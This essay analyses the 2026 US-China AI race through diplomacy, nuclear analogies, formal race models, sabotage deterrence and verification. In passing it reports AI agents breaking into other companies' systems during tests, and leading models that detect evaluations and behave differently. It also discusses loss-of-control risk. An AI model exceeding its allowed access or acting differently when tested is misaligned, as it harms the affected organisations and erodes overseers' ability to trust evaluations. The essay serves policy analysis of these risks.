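None of this proves the story false. Companies would have a reason to emphasise Chinese progress whether or not it was real, just as the US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles, so their warnings are weak evidence either way. The article accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. Aschenbrenner's fund may show that he was sincere, since he has invested on the basis of his own predictions. Transformer also has an interest, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported research groups that influenced Biden's policy on China.

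Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Private investment now gives the United States an enormous advantage, whatever governments were spending at the time. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In a November 2026 essay, summarised in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that AI researchers would have to leave their default path.

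### Is this another Manhattan Project?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both comparisons leave out that the original project was mostly a race against a German effort that had stayed small.

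*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Nuclear technology and AI could both bring great benefits and kill huge numbers of people. Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb several years before anyone could make one, and many AI researchers now think they are in a similar position. Because few companies can make advanced chips, a government can control them somewhat as it controls enriched uranium.

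AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. A country could give up nuclear weapons and still run its hospitals and factories, but hardly any government would give up AI altogether, so an agreement would have to limit particular systems or ways of training them. Hatz finds that most scholars therefore avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, although there could be one in military AI.

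Private companies are also doing most of the building. General Groves worked for a government that could close his factories and decide when to use the bomb. Gibbons points out that a few company heads now decide when to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Investors expect a profit, so these companies have a reason to continue even without a foreign rival. American companies plan to invest more than $500 billion a year, which is equivalent to about 1.6 per cent of national income, four times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

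The physicists knew they had succeeded when the first bomb exploded in New Mexico. AI has no such moment, because each model is somewhat better than the last and people will disagree about which one counts as AGI. The Cipher Brief article concludes that no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner would reply that automating AI research is such a threshold. This is probably their most important disagreement, because a country can accept being second if the leader never gains a decisive advantage.

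China's progress in AI is easier to judge than Germany's progress on the atomic bomb was in 1942. American scientists then had almost no information about the German project, but anyone can now download and test many of China's best models. Secret models are harder to assess, though they may not stay secret for long. Ord cites Soviet spying at Los Alamos to argue that rival AI teams would learn enough to stay close behind. American companies could therefore spend a great deal to get ahead and still have little time to be careful.

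Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it contains warnings about failed policies. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, think the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviets believed it would preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

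A similar problem arises when Americans propose slowing AI down while keeping the best chips from China. Two days after Amodei's September essay recommended both measures, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War plan to hold back a rival. China's complaint is self-interested, but China would have little reason to sign an agreement that froze the American lead.

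### Talks between the two governments

Trump rejected a slowdown too. On the same day as the Chinese statement, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that China was the only one happy about it. But both governments were preparing to discuss the risks, as they had in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in September 2026 officials held the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

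Trump and Xi then met at the White House. They agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

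An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, China might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone explained. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

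Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such details in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, describes plans to discuss how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. Bessent's list for the same talks included ways of testing advanced models before release. These steps would be useful, but none would limit how fast either country develops AI.

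Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

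The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This would go further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the new understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Without an answer, neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its promise.

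Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a clear change from September, but gave no details. In Shenzhen he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and he told Fox News that he wanted moderate rules as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan may be right, but neither government has publicly proposed such a treaty to the other, so the claim that no agreement could stop both sides remains untested.

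The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). By early December it was still unclear whether that meeting had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Shortly before the summit, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He also said it would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region.

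## What models of a race say about safety

A race can make AI more dangerous if developers save time by taking fewer precautions. Researchers using simple mathematical models have found that learning about a rival sometimes increases the danger. Others argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to, or that the United States and China could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Much depends on how big an advantage a small lead would bring, and on how well each side could find out what the other was building.

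### A leader and a follower

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

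A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

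- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, which is worth just under *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better for the follower if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it sets *s* to *D*/*e*, or to 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

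For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth 0.2 to the follower. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8. The more capable team wins in both cases, but it is less careful than it would be without a race.

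This partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful. But the lead it needs depends on how much the follower would hate to lose. With enmity at 0.5, the leader needs a lead of 0.5 for complete safety, and with enmity at 1 it needs a lead of 1. A country that promises to dominate its rival therefore makes its own lead less useful for safety.

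The model leaves out the option of not building, so it can show how carefully teams would race but not whether they should. It also assumes that precautions always slow teams down. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that developers may need to make their AI somewhat safe for it to be effective in the real world. The pauses of 2026 support this objection, since OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to fix models that broke into other companies' computers. But a developer could fix these problems and still neglect a danger that would appear only in much more capable systems.

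### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A larger *µ* makes capability more important, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
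|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and if it was going to win anyway, doing so would only make its AI more dangerous. Under openness, when both teams know both capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut corners. Under secrecy, when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Secrecy is therefore safer than openness in the top two rows. In the bottom row, skill matters so little that every team counts as weak, and openness is safer.

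More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, and everything else as in the top row, the risk when all the capabilities are known rises from 42 to 67 per cent.

These results are consistent with Belfield's advice to find out whether there is a race before joining it, because the teams in the model already know that they have rivals and learn only how capable those rivals are. News that there is no rival always improves safety, since a team on its own has no reason to cut corners. News that the rival is far behind also helps, because a leader chooses complete safety once its lead is at least *e*. The Allies' discoveries about Germany in 1944 and the American missile estimate of 1961 were news of this kind, although the builders mostly ignored it. News that a rival is close makes the race more dangerous, which fits Ord's view that accurate information about Germany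 before 1942 would probably have sped up the American bomb.

The danger of openness also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let luck affect the outcome. A leader whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and more than 99 per cent if it is 30.

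When *m* is low, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so both states stay careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If automated research turned every small lead in AI into a large one, as Aschenbrenner expects, the United States and China might be safer not knowing exactly how they compared, but they would be safer knowing if breakthroughs still depended heavily on luck.

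Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical cases that fit the model. When the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, it hurried to catch up. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because the researchers chose them and none provides a measure of *m*. The missile build-up, another of their examples, fits less well, since it mainly shows a country buying more weapons and gives little evidence of how carefully it developed them.

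They also consider races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because the other's carelessness can still harm it. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and both states' precautions count equally, each may choose as little as half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted. Real AI development is closer to this case, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won a race.

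### Desperate followers and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a longer race in which the follower can catch up. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile follower that is not so far behind may use the technology before it is safe, because that gamble is its best hope of winning. Helping that follower catch up would reduce the danger to everyone.

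American chip controls could put China in this position if they kept it behind but still capable, and if China saw an American victory as a disaster. But the model cannot show how hostile China is. If China is holding back because it is too far behind or only moderately hostile, helping it catch up would increase the risk.

Stafford and his colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so neither state dares to use it. If research reduces that chance to 10 per cent and one state then uses the system, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. If a state had been willing to use the system anyway, the same research would have cut the risk by two thirds. Safety research is therefore most clearly useful when states are already using the riskiest systems, or when it removes nearly all of the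 danger.

### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then create three dangers:

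- **War.** A rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. For a lead to be decisive, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so a coup would be much easier. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

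A rival that did not understand what was at stake might not attack, but it would not be racing either. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but huge data centres are hard to hide. A rival that expected to win might hold back too, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. A rival that can steal the research by spying erases the American lead, while one that cannot has more reason to attack.

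Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, refraining is better unless the chance that the rival is building exceeds about 89 per cent. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

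That inference depends on treating a rival's victory as only slightly worse than a race, yet they also say that a government would regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If a rival's victory were worth −71 instead of 0, building would become the better choice once the chance of a rival programme passed 10 per cent. They themselves give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it would build if it cared only about its own survival.

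Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who accept both assumptions. A government might instead want to lead in AI because it expects gradual economic benefits. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is a different policy. A government might also think it could control superintelligence, and the case for restraint would then have to rest on the other two dangers.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn about war and loss of control. Their third danger is that the United States could lose the race. This counts against racing only if racing makes the rival go faster, because a country that held back could fall behind too. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but might feel forced to if the United States treated it as a rival in such a race. China's response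 to Mythos makes that plausible, although provocation would matter less if the Chinese government had already decided to race.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over computer research that seems harmless. But a government might take that risk if it could see the other side's AI improving itself very quickly.

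Rendall and colleagues also describe less direct ways a race could lead to war. AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might each expect to win. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. A government that feared a rival's AI could find its submarines might also be quicker to shoot in a crisis.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, no country would gain a decisive advantage, which would weaken both the military case for racing and the reason for a preventive attack. Governments could still start a war if they wrongly believed superintelligence would give one country that advantage.

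Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a partly effective alignment method might persuade a government to build a superintelligence it had been avoiding because it seemed too dangerous.

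### Deterrence by sabotage

About six weeks after his advertisement urging Trump to win an AI war, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper on how states might prevent each other from winning one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state saw that a rival was close to superintelligence, it could secretly sabotage the project, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If both states expected this, neither would have much reason to try to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

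They see data centres' vulnerability to attack as a possible source of stability, whereas Katzke and Futerman see it as a possible cause of war. Both could be right at different times. The threat of attack might stop a government from starting a project, but if the government went ahead anyway, its rival would have to attack or back down.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. The paper lists as precedents the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. None of these closely matches mutual deterrence between equals, which would be new. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. North Korea had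 already tested a nuclear bomb, but it was far weaker than the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that sabotage could escalate into a wider war. They also warn that AI projects may become much harder to sabotage secretly or over a network. States would then have to rely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security therefore has a drawback in a scheme that relies on sabotage. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed in 2026 could have helped a saboteur as well as a thief or a rogue AI.

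Without a clear moment at which AI becomes superintelligent, governments would also find it hard to agree on what should provoke an attack. A government might attack ordinary research out of nervousness, or hesitate until it was too late. Deterrence would still require verification, because each government would need reliable information about its rival's progress.

### What verification would have to detect

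An agreement to refrain would not need perfect inspections. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would hold back if its estimate of the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell from 20 per cent to less than 10. Suppose that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a secret project and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 5 per cent. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the figure falls to about 11 per cent, still slightly too high. Inspectors would also have to find the project early enough for the other country to respond.

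A treaty covering all AI would be almost impossible to check, because armies, hospitals and shops may use the same models. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn military secrets along the way. Katzke and Futerman think that a ban on superintelligence alone would be easier to verify, since a project to build it would need some of the world's largest data centres, and governments could do their military computing elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to look for several kinds of cheating:

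- **A secret data centre.** Satellites can spot a very large building site, and a data centre's electricity use may also give it away.
- **Forbidden training in a known data centre.** Inspectors would need the kind of inside access that Amodei proposed for evaluators, or chips that could report how people were using them.
- **A project spread across many smaller sites.** Each site might look like an ordinary business.
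- **AI research done by AI.** A company might use chips that normally serve its customers to run AI systems that design their successors.

Better algorithms could make all of this harder by reducing the number of chips needed. Rendall and colleagues think these algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement might therefore work for some years and then need much more intrusive inspections.

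Governments could instead limit what AI models can do, but such limits would be hard to enforce. Tests are imprecise, and leading models can often detect them and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer could also hide its best model and give inspectors a weaker one.

By late 2026, researchers had proposed many more ways to check AI development than anyone had put into practice. Satellite images could already show data centres being built. The outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic could check more than that, but both companies were American and had volunteered to be checked. There was no public sign that the United States or China had let the other's inspectors check how its companies trained AI.

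Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. Rendall and colleagues still leave open whether a limit on superintelligence could be verified and whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. Incident reports and pre-release tests are on the agenda for the November 2026 talks, but neither would let one government find a secret training run in the other's country.
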